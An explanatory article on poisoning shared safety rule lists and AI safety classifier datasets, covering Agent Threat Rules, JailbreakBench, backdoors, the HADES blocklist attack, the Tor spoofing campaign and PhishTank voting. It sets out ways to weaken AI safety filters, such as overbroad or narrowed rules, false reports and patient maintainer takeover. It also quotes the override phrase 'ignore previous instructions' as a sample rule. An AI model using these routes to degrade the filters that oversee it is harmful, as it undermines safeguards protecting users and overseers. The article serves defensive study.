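# Poisoning of community-maintained safety rule lists and classifier data

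## How shared blocklists and safety datasets are made, and what poisoning them means

Poisoning a safety filter means changing the material it is built from so that the filter makes the errors an attacker wants. Community-maintained filters are particularly at risk because strangers supply much of that material. Volunteers submit spammers' addresses, phishing domains, patterns that match advertisements, and examples of abusive text. Companies and other volunteers then build these contributions into mail servers, browsers and AI products, whose users have often never heard of the lists they rely on.

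A blocklist is a shared list of addresses, domains or patterns that software refuses or hides. Each filter rule is one line of the list and sets what to block and where. An exception rule lets through something that another rule would block. The ad-blocking list EasyList uses exception rules for pages that would otherwise break. A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to classify text or other input as allowed or not allowed. For the classifiers that guard language models, many examples come from red-team datasets, which are collections of attempts to make an AI system misbehave, gathered to test a system or train its defences. Many of these attempts are jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model do what its safety training forbids.

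A maintainer has permission to accept changes to a list or dataset. A contributor is anyone without that permission who submits rules, reports, votes, labels or examples.

### From a report to a working rule

Agent Threat Rules is an open list of patterns for recognising attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as file access or web requests. In June 2026 it held 652 rules. Anyone can propose another by opening an issue (a public ticket) on GitHub, which hosts the project's files, and giving the type of attack, a description and one example. A bot turns the issue into a draft and opens a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when a maintainer merges it. The draft has no detection pattern until someone, possibly the contributor, writes one. The project's *Contribute* page describes a faster route, in which a language model analyses a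 newly observed attack and drafts the whole rule within hours.

The finished rule is a short text file. A sample in the project's README, its introductory document, has the number ATR-2026-00001, a severity of "high" and a pattern that matches "ignore previous instructions", with or without the word "all". The file also includes tests for the rule. The sample rule must match a demand to ignore previous instructions and reveal the product's hidden ones, but not a polite request to ignore a typo in the previous message. A new rule needs at least one test of each kind, and a rule that the project rates as stable needs five. Before a merge, Agent Threat Rules runs an automatic check of the file and a precision test, which measures how many of a rule's hits are real attacks. The community also reviews the proposal.

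After the merge, the project publishes a new version of the list, and the software that uses the list switches to it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit copies the rules automatically every week, and Cisco runs them in its AI Defense product. When a rule matches, any software that conforms to the format must report the rule's number. Someone whose harmless message triggers an alarm can therefore find the rule, read why it matched and ask the project to remove it. Once a maintainer deletes the rule, the error disappears from every copy that updates.

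This process can be very fast. On May 11, 2026, a Microsoft coding agent posted four test samples for two newly published vulnerabilities, and a little over two hours later Agent Threat Rules had released two new rules, which matched two of the samples. That speed is useful against a new attack, but a bad rule could be released just as quickly, and the weekly copying would carry it into Microsoft's toolkit unless someone there caught it.

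### From a submitted prompt to a trained classifier

A training example starts in much the same way. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-team datasets. They found that practitioners write prompts from scratch, rework older collections or draw on people's interactions with models.

JailbreakBench, an academic project that compares jailbreaks and defences, accepts jailbreak prompts from outside contributors. According to its README, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms' page *jailbreakbench*, contributors should submit one jailbreak for each of 100 forbidden behaviours against each of two open models, 200 in all, though they may leave gaps. They run the project's software to measure how often the prompts succeed, then open an issue and upload the resulting file. Each stored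 record contains the goal, the prompt, the model's answer and a true-or-false label for whether the jailbreak worked.

JailbreakBench predicts that its collection of prompts will speed up the safety training of future models. A developer who wants a classifier can download such prompts, label them "not allowed", mix them with harmless text and train on the result. New datasets also reuse entries from older ones. JailbreakBench took 45 of its 100 harmful behaviours from earlier collections. An error in an old dataset can therefore turn up in a new one whose makers never dealt with the person who introduced it.

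During training the example stops being a separate thing. A classifier's behaviour depends on its weights, which in a large model number in the billions. For an example *x* with label *y*, the training program measures the error *L* of the current verdict and shifts all the weights *w* a little in the direction that reduces it:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∇*L*(*w*(old); *x*, *y*)

Here η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇*L* measures how steeply the error rises as each weight increases. One falsely labelled example changes many weights by tiny amounts, so its effect isn't confined to any particular weight. Nobody can simply subtract that effect afterwards, because each later training step depends on the weights left by the steps before it.

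Deleting a poisoned example from the dataset affects models trained on the dataset later, but not the one already running. The straightforward repair is to clean the data and retrain the model, which requires knowing which examples to remove. A classifier's decisions don't include a rule number that would help identify those examples.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoning attacks that range from flipped labels, which make a model worse overall, to backdoors. A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants in a trained model and that takes effect only when the input contains a chosen feature. In text, the feature may be a word, a sentence or a style of writing. The model stays as accurate as before on input without the feature, so an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the backdoor.

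Defenders can remove suspicious examples before training, or favour examples that look reliable during training. The defences that Li and colleagues list for a finished model need access to its weights and a small set of examples known to be clean. A team that uses someone else's classifier over the internet cannot access the weights, and a team that took all its examples from one open collection may not have a clean set.

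OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, falls between pattern lists and classifiers trained on large datasets. It is a language model with published weights that, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), classifies text by a written policy the user supplies. Because the policy is ordinary prose, a person can read it, delete a bad sentence and get verdicts under the corrected text at once, without retraining the model. The effect of a sentence is harder to predict than that of a pattern, since it depends on how the model interprets it, so it has to be tested. OpenAI provides test cases with its example policies, which developers can rerun after each edit. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends this approach where a harm is new or samples are scarce and speed matters less, which leaves many other cases to trained classifiers.

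### Counting a filter's errors

Overblocking means blocking harmless things, and each instance is a false positive. A blind spot is a kind of harmful input that a filter regularly misses, and each miss is a false negative. The counts below are calculated from percentages that Agent Threat Rules published in June 2026 for its default setting, which uses every rule the project has not retired.

| Input | Total | Flagged | Let through |
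|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless samples | 65,000 | about 5,850 (false positives) | about 59,150 |
| Jailbreaks collected from real use | 650 | 632 | 18 (false negatives) |
| Harmful requests from the HarmBench collection | 400 | 11 | 389 (false negatives) |

These errors occurred without any poisoning. The rules look for wording typical of known attacks, while HarmBench consists mostly of direct requests for harmful things, which the project leaves to other defences. Adam Lin, who maintains the list, pointed out in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* that every rule in a slightly earlier round of such tests had passed its own test cases. Rules that work individually can therefore still leave a very large gap in coverage. The project also offers a stricter setting for automatic blocking, which uses only mature rules backed by a second check. This setting reduces the false positives to roughly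 156 of the 65,000 but catches fewer attacks.

Poisoning changes which inputs the rules flag. An overly broad pattern adds to the 5,850 harmless inputs wrongly flagged, while deleting or narrowing a pattern adds to the 18 jailbreaks missed. When the project retired a single rule against one variant of a well-known jailbreak during ordinary maintenance, the share of the 650 jailbreaks it caught fell from 98.0% to 97.2%, or about five more prompts let through. A hostile contributor who persuaded the maintainer to delete the same rule would cause the same drop, and the record of changes would look no different.

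Evasion means disguising an input so that an unaltered filter misses it. Li and colleagues distinguish it from poisoning by the access it requires, since an evader only manipulates inputs while the model is in use and doesn't need to get anything into the training data. Paraphrase is an obvious way to evade a list of patterns, and Agent Threat Rules caught none of the 4,360 samples in two academic collections that rely on paraphrase.

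Someone evading a filter has to disguise each message, but once a filter is poisoned, anyone who knows about the gap can get messages through wherever the list is used, until somebody fixes it. Poisoning can also make a filter block an innocent party, which evasion can't.

Defenders use evasions to improve both shared rule lists and classifiers. Agent Threat Rules calls a report of a successful bypass the most valuable contribution anyone can make, and each confirmed report becomes a new test. Developers who retrain a classifier on the jailbreaks they have caught follow the same reasoning. This is good practice, but it also lets people who attack the filter influence how it changes.

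### Ways in

An outsider can change a list or dataset without breaking into any computer, in at least these ways:

- Contributing an entry. The outsider sends in a rule that is too broad, an exception that is too generous or a training example with the wrong label, and counts on the reviewer to miss it. Tests that the author of a rule also wrote are little protection here.
- Reporting or voting. Many lists act on complaints, or on the number of people who agree with one. At Agent Threat Rules, a confirmed report of a false positive adds the reported text to the sentences that a rule must leave alone. Whoever gets a real attack accepted as harmless has narrowed the rule without writing a line of it.
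- Staging false evidence for an automatic sensor. Email blocklists, for instance, use spamtraps, which are addresses that no real person uses, kept so that their owners can treat whoever writes to them as a spammer. An attacker who causes an innocent server to write to one has produced evidence against it.
- Putting pressure on a maintainer. Legal threats, official-looking complaints and sheer persistence can all bring about a change that the maintainer would not have made on the merits.
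- Becoming a maintainer. Someone does useful work until the project grants the right to accept changes, or takes over a part that nobody else looks after.

Pressure and promotion succeed even where reviewers read every entry carefully, because they target the reviewers themselves. They also take longer or expose the attacker more than a false report, which takes a few minutes and can be tried again under another name.

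### Who may contribute to AI safety projects, and who approves

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that hosts open-source software for teams that deal with abuse on online platforms. Anyone can join its ROOST Model Community, where users of open safety models meet the developers. In March 2026, OpenAI used the community to release written policies for protecting teenagers, including policies on graphic violence, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) names two outside organisations that advised on the policies, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, and invites anyone to contribute changes or further policies through the community's GitHub pages.

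Under ROOST's *Project Roles*, each project has one or more maintainers, who decide what to merge. ROOST appoints the first maintainers, who may then add or replace others at their discretion. ROOST publishes maintainers' names or account names in a file and can remove them for inactivity or misconduct. Long-term contributors who have done significant work are strong candidates for promotion.

Bertucio writes in *Open by Design* that ROOST, for contributors' safety, lets them use pseudonyms and doesn't require them to attach an email address to their public work. People who study abusers have good reason to want this protection. But it also makes it hard to tell whether two helpful contributors are the same person, and a patient attacker moving into more senior roles would look much like an honest volunteer.

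Bertucio reassures readers that code review is mandatory and that the public code contains infrastructure rather than any platform's signals or decision logic. The second point holds for a tool like Osprey, ROOST's engine for running rules, because each platform writes its own rules. It is weaker for shared policies, because the text of a policy is decision logic. OpenAI does urge developers to adapt the policies to their own products, so a second person should read a bad sentence before it takes effect. Community feedback could also reach the model's weights, though more slowly. On the model page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI commits to using the community's feedback in future releases, though it decides which feedback to use.

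In Osprey 1.0, an analyst has to submit each rule change as a pull request, which ROOST found was slowing people down. The 2026 roadmap includes rule editing without code and a shadow mode for testing rules before production. The shadow mode should expose many overbroad rules, but removing the pull request may also remove a colleague's review of the change, unless the new editor keeps that step.

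Microsoft, Cisco and Gen Digital, the parent company of Norton and Avast, have merged Agent Threat Rules into their tools, but Lin alone makes the project's final decisions. The project has planned a nine-seat steering committee but had not formed it as of June 2026. Under its sponsorship plan, the project would pay for a second maintainer once donations reached $8,000 a month, but its Open Collective page shows a balance of $0. The plan describes reliance on one person as the risk that corporate sponsors raise most.

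Open red-team datasets tend to be vaguer about approval. JailbreakBench merges a new defence only after approving a pull request. For submitted prompts, its README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, includes upload instructions but no reviewer or standard for acceptance. Public calls for submissions can also bring in many examples at once. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, a contest to find prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures, received 1,500 pairs of prompts and images in its first round in 2023. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that red-teaming research mostly reports how often attacks succeed and seldom examines how the datasets were made. For many collections, outsiders may therefore find it hard to learn who, if anyone, checked a given example.

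The READMEs of Agent Threat Rules and JailbreakBench, and ROOST's roadmap and rules on project roles, contain no reports of anyone poisoning these projects. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the projects are young, none of these documents is an incident log, and a successful backdoor would not have changed a classifier's ordinary test scores.

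## Email blocklists: innocent servers listed on false evidence

Email blocklists are much older than the AI safety projects described above, and researchers have tested directly whether an outsider can manipulate them. On many lists, nobody reviews an entry before it takes effect. When a sensor receives suspicious mail, software adds the sender to the list, and mail servers around the world begin to refuse the sender's messages.

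Lewis and Sergeant's *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (2012) dates the first public list of this kind to 1997 and puts the number in operation by 2012 at more than 700. The lists are called DNS-based because providers publish their entries through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to look up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com.

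### How a mail server looks up a sender

Suppose a server with the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message. The receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the name of a blocklist and looks up the result in the DNS:

99.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org

The last part of this name belongs to Spamhaus, the most widely used provider. If the sender is on the list, the DNS returns a code in the form of an address beginning with 127. Spamhaus uses 127.0.0.2 for sources of spam and 127.0.0.4 for machines infected with malware. If the sender isn't on the list, the DNS replies that no such name exists. The lookup happens before the message's content arrives, so the receiving server can refuse the message without reading it. The sender then gets a bounce message, which often names the blocklist.

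Other lists contain domains. To check a sender at example.com, the receiving server looks up example.com.dbl.spamhaus.org. The server can refuse mail from a listed sender or count the listing as one of several factors in a spam score.

### What counts as evidence of spam

*HADES Attack*, a paper by Li, Lu and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2025, studied the published policies of 29 blocklist providers. The providers' most important source of evidence was the spamtrap, an email address that either has never been used or once belonged to a real person and has since expired. Providers put spamtraps where address-harvesting programs will find them but ordinary correspondents won't. Some providers also monitor mail passing through filtering servers they run for customers, or take data from partner organisations.

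The Passive Spam Block List (PSBL) lists an IP address when one of its traps receives email from it, according to the operator's website. The entry later expires, and the users of a real mail server can remove it sooner themselves. The operator expects honest servers to be listed only briefly, while hijacked home computers stay on the list because their owners never notice.

SpamCop, a list that belongs to Cisco, combines trap hits with complaints from its users. Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, reproduces the scoring rules. For *t* trap reports and *u* user reports, the basic score is:

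*u* + 5*t*, if *t* is less than 6
*u* + *t*², if *t* is 6 or more

SpamCop gives an address a score of 13 for two trap reports and three user reports, and 52 for seven trap reports and three user reports. Recent reports count up to four times as much as those from two days earlier, and reports more than a week old don't count. SpamCop compares the total with the address's reputation, never lists an address on a single report, and removes it after 24 hours without a new report. It therefore requires more evidence than PSBL, but still gives trap reports far more weight than user reports.

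Blocklists have a good reason to give traps that weight. PhishTank, a list of phishing sites, relies on votes, which people can cast dishonestly, whereas a trap only records who wrote to it. A trap's owner doesn't subscribe it to newsletters or give its address to friends, so whoever writes to it has presumably harvested or guessed the address. But this reasoning assumes that the owner of the sending server chose the recipient. Many servers send mail to addresses that other people choose, and an attacker who knows a trap's address can make such a server send mail to it.

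### The HADES experiment

Li and colleagues first measured how much damage a false listing could do. Coremail, a large Chinese email company, gave them access to 190 million bounce messages from June 2022 to September 2023, which they searched for the names of blocklist providers. The messages indicated that 307,244 domains used a blocklist, and more than 90% of them used Spamhaus. Among the 100 domains that received the most mail in Coremail's records, 53 used a blocklist, and all 53 used Spamhaus. The true numbers are probably higher, because some servers refuse mail without naming the blocklist they used.

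Roughly 95% of the domains relied on a single provider, so one false entry could make them refuse an honest sender. In a separate test of 15 popular email services, seven, including Outlook, Yahoo and iCloud, refused more than 99% of the messages from an address that Spamhaus had listed.

The researchers then tried to get their own servers listed. They rented the servers from Alibaba Cloud, which had agreed to the experiment, and sent harmless messages from them to suspected traps and other sensors. Fourteen of the 29 providers listed the servers, all within 24 hours. Spamhaus did so within three minutes, after three messages to a single trap domain. The table gives the times for some of the lists, averaged over three runs. Where several kinds of sensor led to a listing, it shows the fastest time.

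| List | Time until listed | Time until automatic removal |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus, addresses | 3 minutes | 7 days |
| Brukalai | 1 hour | 30 days |
| SpamCop | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Senderscore | 12 hours | 10 days |
| PSBL | 24 hours | 14 days |
| Spamhaus, domains | 6 hours | 14 days |

Most listings lasted between 7 and 30 days. Li and colleagues' conference slides sum up the gap between listing and removal times as "3 minutes in, 7 days out". SpamCop was the exception. Its entries switched on and off for three days and then disappeared, which fits a score that fades when reports stop. Such a score doesn't explain why SpamCop took longer than Spamhaus to add entries, and Li and colleagues think much of that difference comes from how often each provider publishes an updated list.

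An attacker can use the same weakness against someone else in several ways. A customer of an email company can write to a trap through the company's servers. An outsider can enter a trap's address in a website's newsletter or password-reset form, and the website's server then sends the damaging mail. Of the 100 most popular websites, 53 offer news or product updates by email, and almost all can send a password reset.

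Forged email can also get a domain blocklisted. Anyone can write any domain in a message's sender field, so mail servers use two standard checks against forgery. SPF tests whether the domain's owner has authorised the sending server, and DKIM tests a cryptographic signature. Li and colleagues sent messages to spam traps that failed both checks and carried the names of domains they controlled. Spamhaus, Surbl and Junkemailfilter listed the domains anyway. An attacker could therefore damage a domain's reputation without sending any mail from its owner's server.

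For ethical reasons, the team attacked only its own machines, which were new and had no record of sending legitimate mail, so a provider might be slower to list a well-known sender. The result also doesn't show that the other 15 providers are safe, because the team tested only some of what an attacker could try.

Coremail's records show that on February 6, 2023, the email provider's customers sent 1,690 messages to Spamhaus traps. That day, other servers refused 476,108 messages, about 25 times the daily average, because Coremail's servers were on Spamhaus lists. Li and colleagues attribute the refusals to the trap messages. Many of the messages that customers sent to traps over the 15 months studied went to mistyped addresses, since some traps use misspelt versions of popular domains. The paper doesn't establish how many of the 1,690 were honest mistakes, and a hijacked account could also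 produce such a surge. Either way, the other customers on those servers had done nothing to cause the refusals.

### Which servers providers could list

Blocklist providers can protect important senders with an allowlist of addresses they won't block. Only four of the 29 providers publish theirs, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence of protection. A server that appears on a blocklist evidently isn't on that provider's allowlist. The researchers identified 50,987 outgoing servers of popular email services and websites from a year of Coremail's records, then checked the blocklists for them every 12 hours for two months.

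In that time, 39,201 of the servers, or 77%, appeared on at least one list. This figure measures how many servers could be listed, but it isn't a count of attacks, because large email companies have some customers who do send spam and the study didn't investigate why each server was listed. Many of the 29 lists also have few users, so the number of servers on Spamhaus is a better measure of exposure to serious damage. Spamhaus alone listed 8,826 of the servers, or 17%, including some that belong to Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo.

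A company that sends email from thousands of servers suffers little harm when one is listed, but about half of the popular domains in the study sent from fewer than 20. An attacker would need only a short campaign against one of these domains, and could repeat it every week. Many blocklist providers respond to repeated listings by keeping the address on the list longer or refusing early removal. These penalties make sense for persistent spammers, but they also fall on victims of repeated false evidence, because the provider can't tell the two apart.

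### Registries that delete listed domains

A false listing can disable more than a victim's email. Registries, the companies that run domain endings such as .xyz or .online, can switch off any domain under their endings, and some use blocklists to decide which domains are abusive. When a registry switches off a domain, the website and every other service under that name stop working too.

Li and colleagues monitored 219,961 newly registered domains for a month in mid-2024. Blocklists listed 7,019 of them, and registries took 398 of those offline. Registries removed more than half of the listed domains under 11 domain endings, but fewer than one in ten under the others. Dotstrategy, ShortDot, XYZ.COM and Radix run those 11 endings. Radix acted about a day after a listing, and Dotstrategy and ShortDot acted after about five days.

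The four registries together manage 51 domain endings. The researchers treat every domain under them as vulnerable, which goes further than their measurements support. The sampled domains were new, and many may really have been abusive. The researchers also didn't test whether a forged listing would lead to a deletion. A registry might take more care over an established business, and XYZ.COM's varying delays suggest that it consults more than one source. Still, three blocklist providers accepted forged domains in the experiment, including Spamhaus, the main basis for the registries' removals.

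### Proposed fixes and the objection of cost

Some of the fixes Li and colleagues propose would improve the evidence that blocklist providers use. Providers could make their traps harder to tell from ordinary mailboxes and stop using domains that honest people reach by mistyping an address. They could require evidence from several sensors and examine samples of the mail. Before listing a domain, they could run SPF and DKIM checks, which would stop the forgeries used in the experiment. Broader allowlists would protect well-known senders but would probably still leave out small organisations.

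Examining the mail would help most where an outsider had triggered a password reset or a newsletter, because a reviewer could see that the message was ordinary. It would help less against a malicious customer, who can send real spam through the server. The dispute is then over whether the server's other customers should be blocked too. The researchers suggest entries that combine a domain with an address, so that a receiving server could refuse one customer's mail and accept the rest.

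Other fixes limit the damage after a false listing. Mail companies and registries could consult several lists before they act, and blocklist providers could let victims leave a list early. Early removal is often difficult now. Gbudb doesn't offer it, and Uceprotect, Spfbl and Backscatterer charge up to $500 for it. S5h accepts requests only from the listed address itself, which excludes anyone who rents space on a shared mail server.

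The team reported the problem to all 14 providers that had listed its servers. By the time of publication, five had confirmed receipt and discussed the report. Spfbl promised a fix. SpamCop and Mailspike accepted that the attack works but objected that defences would cost too much. Gbudb and Surbl recognised the danger but said it didn't affect them much, although Surbl had listed forged domains in the experiment. The other nine, including Spamhaus, had not yet responded.

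Cost is a stronger objection to some fixes than to others. SpamCop handles millions of complaints a day, so examining mail samples or building a much larger allowlist could be expensive. Checking SPF and DKIM is routine for mail software, but SpamCop and Mailspike list IP addresses and have no forged domains to exclude, so the check would help them little and the more useful fixes would cost more. Providers may also lack a strong reason to pay, because a false listing mainly harms the listed sender and its correspondents. Li and colleagues suspect that some providers see themselves as suppliers of information and regard refusing mail as somebody else's decision.

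### Forged packets against the Tor network

The HADES study doesn't document a real attacker using its method. In October and November 2024, however, somebody used a different kind of false evidence against Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through relays, which are servers run largely by volunteers. A small group of other servers, the directory authorities, maintains the list of relays.

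Each packet of data carries a return address, which the sending computer fills in. The attacker sent connection requests to the remote-login service of many machines, with the addresses of Tor relays as the return addresses. Monitoring systems at the receiving end recorded what looked like break-in attempts by the relays and automatically sent complaints to the relays' hosting companies. The attacker could never complete a login, because the replies went to the relays. But the monitoring systems treated the attempt alone as sufficient evidence, much as a blocklist does when a message reaches a trap.

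*Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that the directory authorities began to receive complaints on October 20. gus, who leads the Tor Project's community team, believes the attacker wanted to get the relays onto blocklists. The attack focused on relays that pass traffic only within the network and therefore have no reason to scan strangers' machines. Some operators noticed stray replies, which are typical of forged return addresses, according to CyberInsider's *Tor relays targeted in IP spoofing campaign causing widespread disruptions*.

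The Tor Project reported that a few relays went offline temporarily and that users noticed nothing. Individual operators described more trouble in their replies to gus's post *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024). One lost ten servers at the hosting company IONOS at once, but she thought her large number of very cheap servers might also have looked suspicious. Another lost a relay without warning. One complaint passed on by the hosting company Hetzner was based on nine connection attempts over two days.

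An operator accused on false evidence could lose a server or only an evening's work, depending largely on how the hosting company handled complaints. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) warned that hosting companies usually take a server down after a few complaints, mostly without an appeal. The volunteer-run non-profit urged companies to verify a complaint before sending it and to let the accused respond. Hetzner was more cautious. The relay operator Pierre Bourdon reported in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (October 30, 2024) that Hetzner's legal team had told him it didn't usually act on reports of this kind.

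On November 7, investigators traced the source of the packets and had it shut down. The Tor Project credited the organisation InterSecLab, Andrew Morris's team at the security company GreyNoise, and its own community. One network operator recorded a last forged packet on November 9 but was still receiving complaints dated November 12. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reported that the attacker's identity was unclear. WatchDogCyberDefense, the service behind many of the complaints, had meanwhile started work on a way to recognise forged addresses.

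Tor's co-founder Roger Dingledine warned Tor operators that somebody could repeat the attack from any hosting company that lets customers send packets with false return addresses. Network operators are supposed to block such packets from leaving their networks, but a victim elsewhere can't force them to. In response, the Tor Project published an explanation and a template that Tor operators could send to their hosting companies.

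False reports have remained a nuisance. In March 2026, Kujau (2026) described warnings from the hosting company Hetzner about a supposed attack by his Tor relay. Nearly all the supposed targets were other Tor servers. He blocked the relay's traffic to two groups of Tor servers to have something to show Hetzner, although another operator had asked people not to interfere with traffic in this way. A third operator advised him not to give in. For more than a year, that operator had checked that the addresses in each such report belonged to Tor and then replied, and Hetzner had accepted every reply. Kujau then said he would probably remove the blocks.

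### What RFC 6471 asks of list operators

Lewis and Sergeant published their guidelines as RFC 6471, part of a series of standards and advice written by internet engineers. RFC 6471 is advice, so list operators are free to ignore it, but people still refer to it. When a network operator asked in June 2025 whether a statement of best practice for blocklists existed, Levine (2025), who wrote the technical description of DNS blocklists, answered "Sort of" and named RFC 6471.

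Lewis and Sergeant ask operators to publish their criteria for adding and removing entries and to follow them. They also ask operators to record the reasons for each listing, though operators may withhold details that would reveal a trap. This exception protects the traps, but it may also prevent a victim of false evidence from seeing and refuting that evidence.

Entries should normally expire. Automatic lists can use short expiry periods because they will quickly detect a sender that resumes its abuse, while an entry for a known spammer's domain can stay much longer. A listed party should have a private way to request removal. The operator should respond within two days and must respond within seven, unless it has already told the applicant that further discussion is pointless. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that many lists remove an address on request with "no questions asked", since a real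 spammer will soon be listed again. They firmly oppose charging for removal, which they compare to a protection racket, and advise mail administrators not to use lists that charge. The fees that Li and colleagues found more than a decade later violate the rule against charging.

These rules reduce the harm from an honest mistake, and they would have shortened many of the listings in the HADES experiment. They offer less protection against someone who deliberately repeats the false evidence, because a list that quickly relists a returning spammer will relist an innocent server just as quickly. Lewis and Sergeant suggest longer lockout periods for people who abuse the removal system, but a victim who keeps asking for removal could easily be suspected of the same abuse.

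Their advice on faulty data collection is more useful here. If a sensor produces improper listings, the operator should disconnect it, delete even slightly doubtful entries and tell users what happened. This would also work after an attack if the operator had recorded which sensor produced each entry and noticed that someone was misusing the sensor. Levine says such misuse is hard to notice because everyone on a blocklist insists the listing is a mistake, many of them are lying, and the occasional real mistake is hard to recognise.

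RFC 6471 deliberately leaves open which listing criteria are good. An operator may list anyone as long as it describes its policy accurately, and administrators who use the list are responsible for the mail they refuse. An operator may therefore list a server for sending a single message to a trap, provided it publishes that rule. The RFC's security section covers operators who list the whole internet or delete every entry, both of which have happened, and the risk that a list's domain will expire and be taken over by a stranger. The section doesn't mention outsiders who feed false evidence to a list that is otherwise working as intended.

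## PhishTank: a phishing list decided by votes

Phishing websites imitate banks and other companies to trick visitors into revealing passwords or account details. PhishTank, a public list of such sites, asks people to look at each reported address and vote on it, whereas many email blocklists add entries automatically. The voting makes it harder to get an innocent site listed with a single piece of false evidence.

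### How a reported address gets a verdict

PhishTank opened in 2006, and Talos, Cisco's security research group, runs it today. According to PhishTank's *FAQ*, anyone with an account can submit a suspicious address on the website or send in the email that contained it. Other account holders examine the page and vote that it is a phish, that it isn't, or that they don't know. A verdict takes more than one vote, and the number depends on the voters' records. PhishTank gives its data away, including to companies that build security tools.

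Some votes have counted more than others since PhishTank launched. eWeek's *Dive into the PhishTank* reported at the time that votes from users with better reputations carried more weight.

### A small core of voters

*Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) examined 200,908 addresses that users submitted to PhishTank between February and September 2007. In 24,254 cases the site went offline before voting finished. Users of 3,798 accounts cast 881,511 votes, an average of 232 per account, but most people voted only a few times. PhishTank had invited many of its busiest voters to become moderators, and the 25 moderators cast 74% of all votes. Two anti-phishing organisations supplied 62% of the addresses from feeds they hadn't checked.

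Participation followed a power law, a distribution in which the number of people falls by a constant factor each time their activity rises by a constant factor. Moore and Clayton fitted the curve to accounts with at least 30 votes. Among these, the share with more than *x* votes was roughly

Pr(*X* > *x*) = (*x* / 30)^(1 − α), with α = 1.646

About 23% of these accounts therefore voted more than 300 times, and about 5% voted more than 3,000 times. Each tenfold rise in activity leaves fewer than a quarter of the accounts, but each casts ten times as many votes, so the smaller group casts more than twice as many votes in total. Another heavily skewed curve might fit the data as well, but the security problem comes from the skew itself.

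People trust crowds because many honest opinions should outweigh a few bad ones. Byzantine fault tolerance is a precise version of this idea from computer science, in which a group of machines can agree on a correct answer as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty or hostile. That guarantee assumes that each member has an equal vote. At PhishTank, 0.7% of the accounts cast three quarters of the votes, so the number of honest members is a poor measure of how safe the result is.

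A verdict also took only about five votes on average, so a hostile group would have needed only a few well-regarded accounts to vote early on an address. Moore and Clayton thought phishers were probably too disorganised to bribe moderators. In a blog post about the study, Light Blue Touchpaper's *How effective is the wisdom of crowds as a security mechanism?*, they also warned that unverified sites might pile up if a few of the most active users stopped voting.

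Crowds also correct errors best when people make their mistakes independently, and PhishTank's voters didn't. Moore (2008), in *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?*, looked at people who were involved in a dispute more than half the time they voted. They voted on the same addresses about a thousand times more often than chance would predict. They could have been conspiring, but Moore thought it more likely that they had all misjudged the same confusing sites.

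### Who made the mistakes

Voters rejected only 3% of the addresses on which they reached a verdict, but the rate was much higher for people who had submitted few addresses. Voters rejected 44% of addresses from people who submitted just one, 30% from people with 2 to 10 submissions, 17% from those with 11 to 100, and 1.2% from the most active submitters. Most of the rejected reports looked like honest mistakes. Some people submitted every link in their spam, and others reported scams that weren't phishing.

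The public records didn't show how each person had voted, so Moore and Clayton measured how often people took part in votes that weren't unanimous. The figure was 14% for accounts with fewer than 100 votes and 3.7% for the busiest accounts. This is a rough measure of error, because a lone voter who is right also ends up in a disputed vote.

Wrong verdicts were harder to find because PhishTank kept no public record of the old verdict when it reversed a decision. Once the researchers noticed this, they rechecked the entries periodically and found 42 reversals. In 39 of these cases, voters had confirmed a site that wasn't phishing. The researchers classed 30 of the sites as legitimate banks and nine as other kinds of scam. Voters had labelled the main addresses of eBay and two American banks, Fifth Third and National City, as phishing. In the other three cases, voters had cleared a phishing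 site. Twelve of the 42 wrong verdicts had been unanimous.

Forty-two errors in more than 176,000 verdicts is a very low rate, though the count includes only mistakes that somebody disputed and the researchers caught. Even a few such mistakes can do serious damage, because users will stop using a filter that blocks eBay.

### How long a vote takes

PhishTank took a median of about 15 hours to reach a verdict, and an average of 46 hours. Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with the private feed of a company that gets phishing sites taken down. Over four weeks in July and August 2007, PhishTank received ordinary phishing addresses an average of about 11 minutes before the company did. The company confirmed them in eight seconds on average, while PhishTank's voters took almost 16 hours longer.

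The eight-second figure makes judging a website look faster than it is. Moore and Clayton suspected that one employee often submitted and confirmed an address in a single step. If so, the eight seconds presumably left out the time spent examining the site. They also couldn't tell whether the company's speed made it less accurate, because its feed didn't include rejected addresses. But the wait at PhishTank was long enough to matter, because people who relied on its verified list weren't protected from a phishing site until the vote on it was over.

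Much of the voters' work was unnecessary. A group known as the rock-phish gang put a different web address in each of its emails, although the addresses led to a limited number of domains. PhishTank treated every address as a new case, so the gang's 3,260 domains accounted for 120,662 submissions and 62% of all votes. The repetition also caused an error, when voters cleared one address on a domain after correctly identifying five others on it as phishing.

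### A reputation that costs almost nothing

PhishTank's developers told Moore and Clayton that they weighted votes by each user's past accuracy and required some correct votes before a user's opinion counted. Suppose an attacker's account votes "phish" on 1,000 addresses without opening any of them. At the 2007 rate, about 970 really are phishing:

970 / 1,000 = 97%

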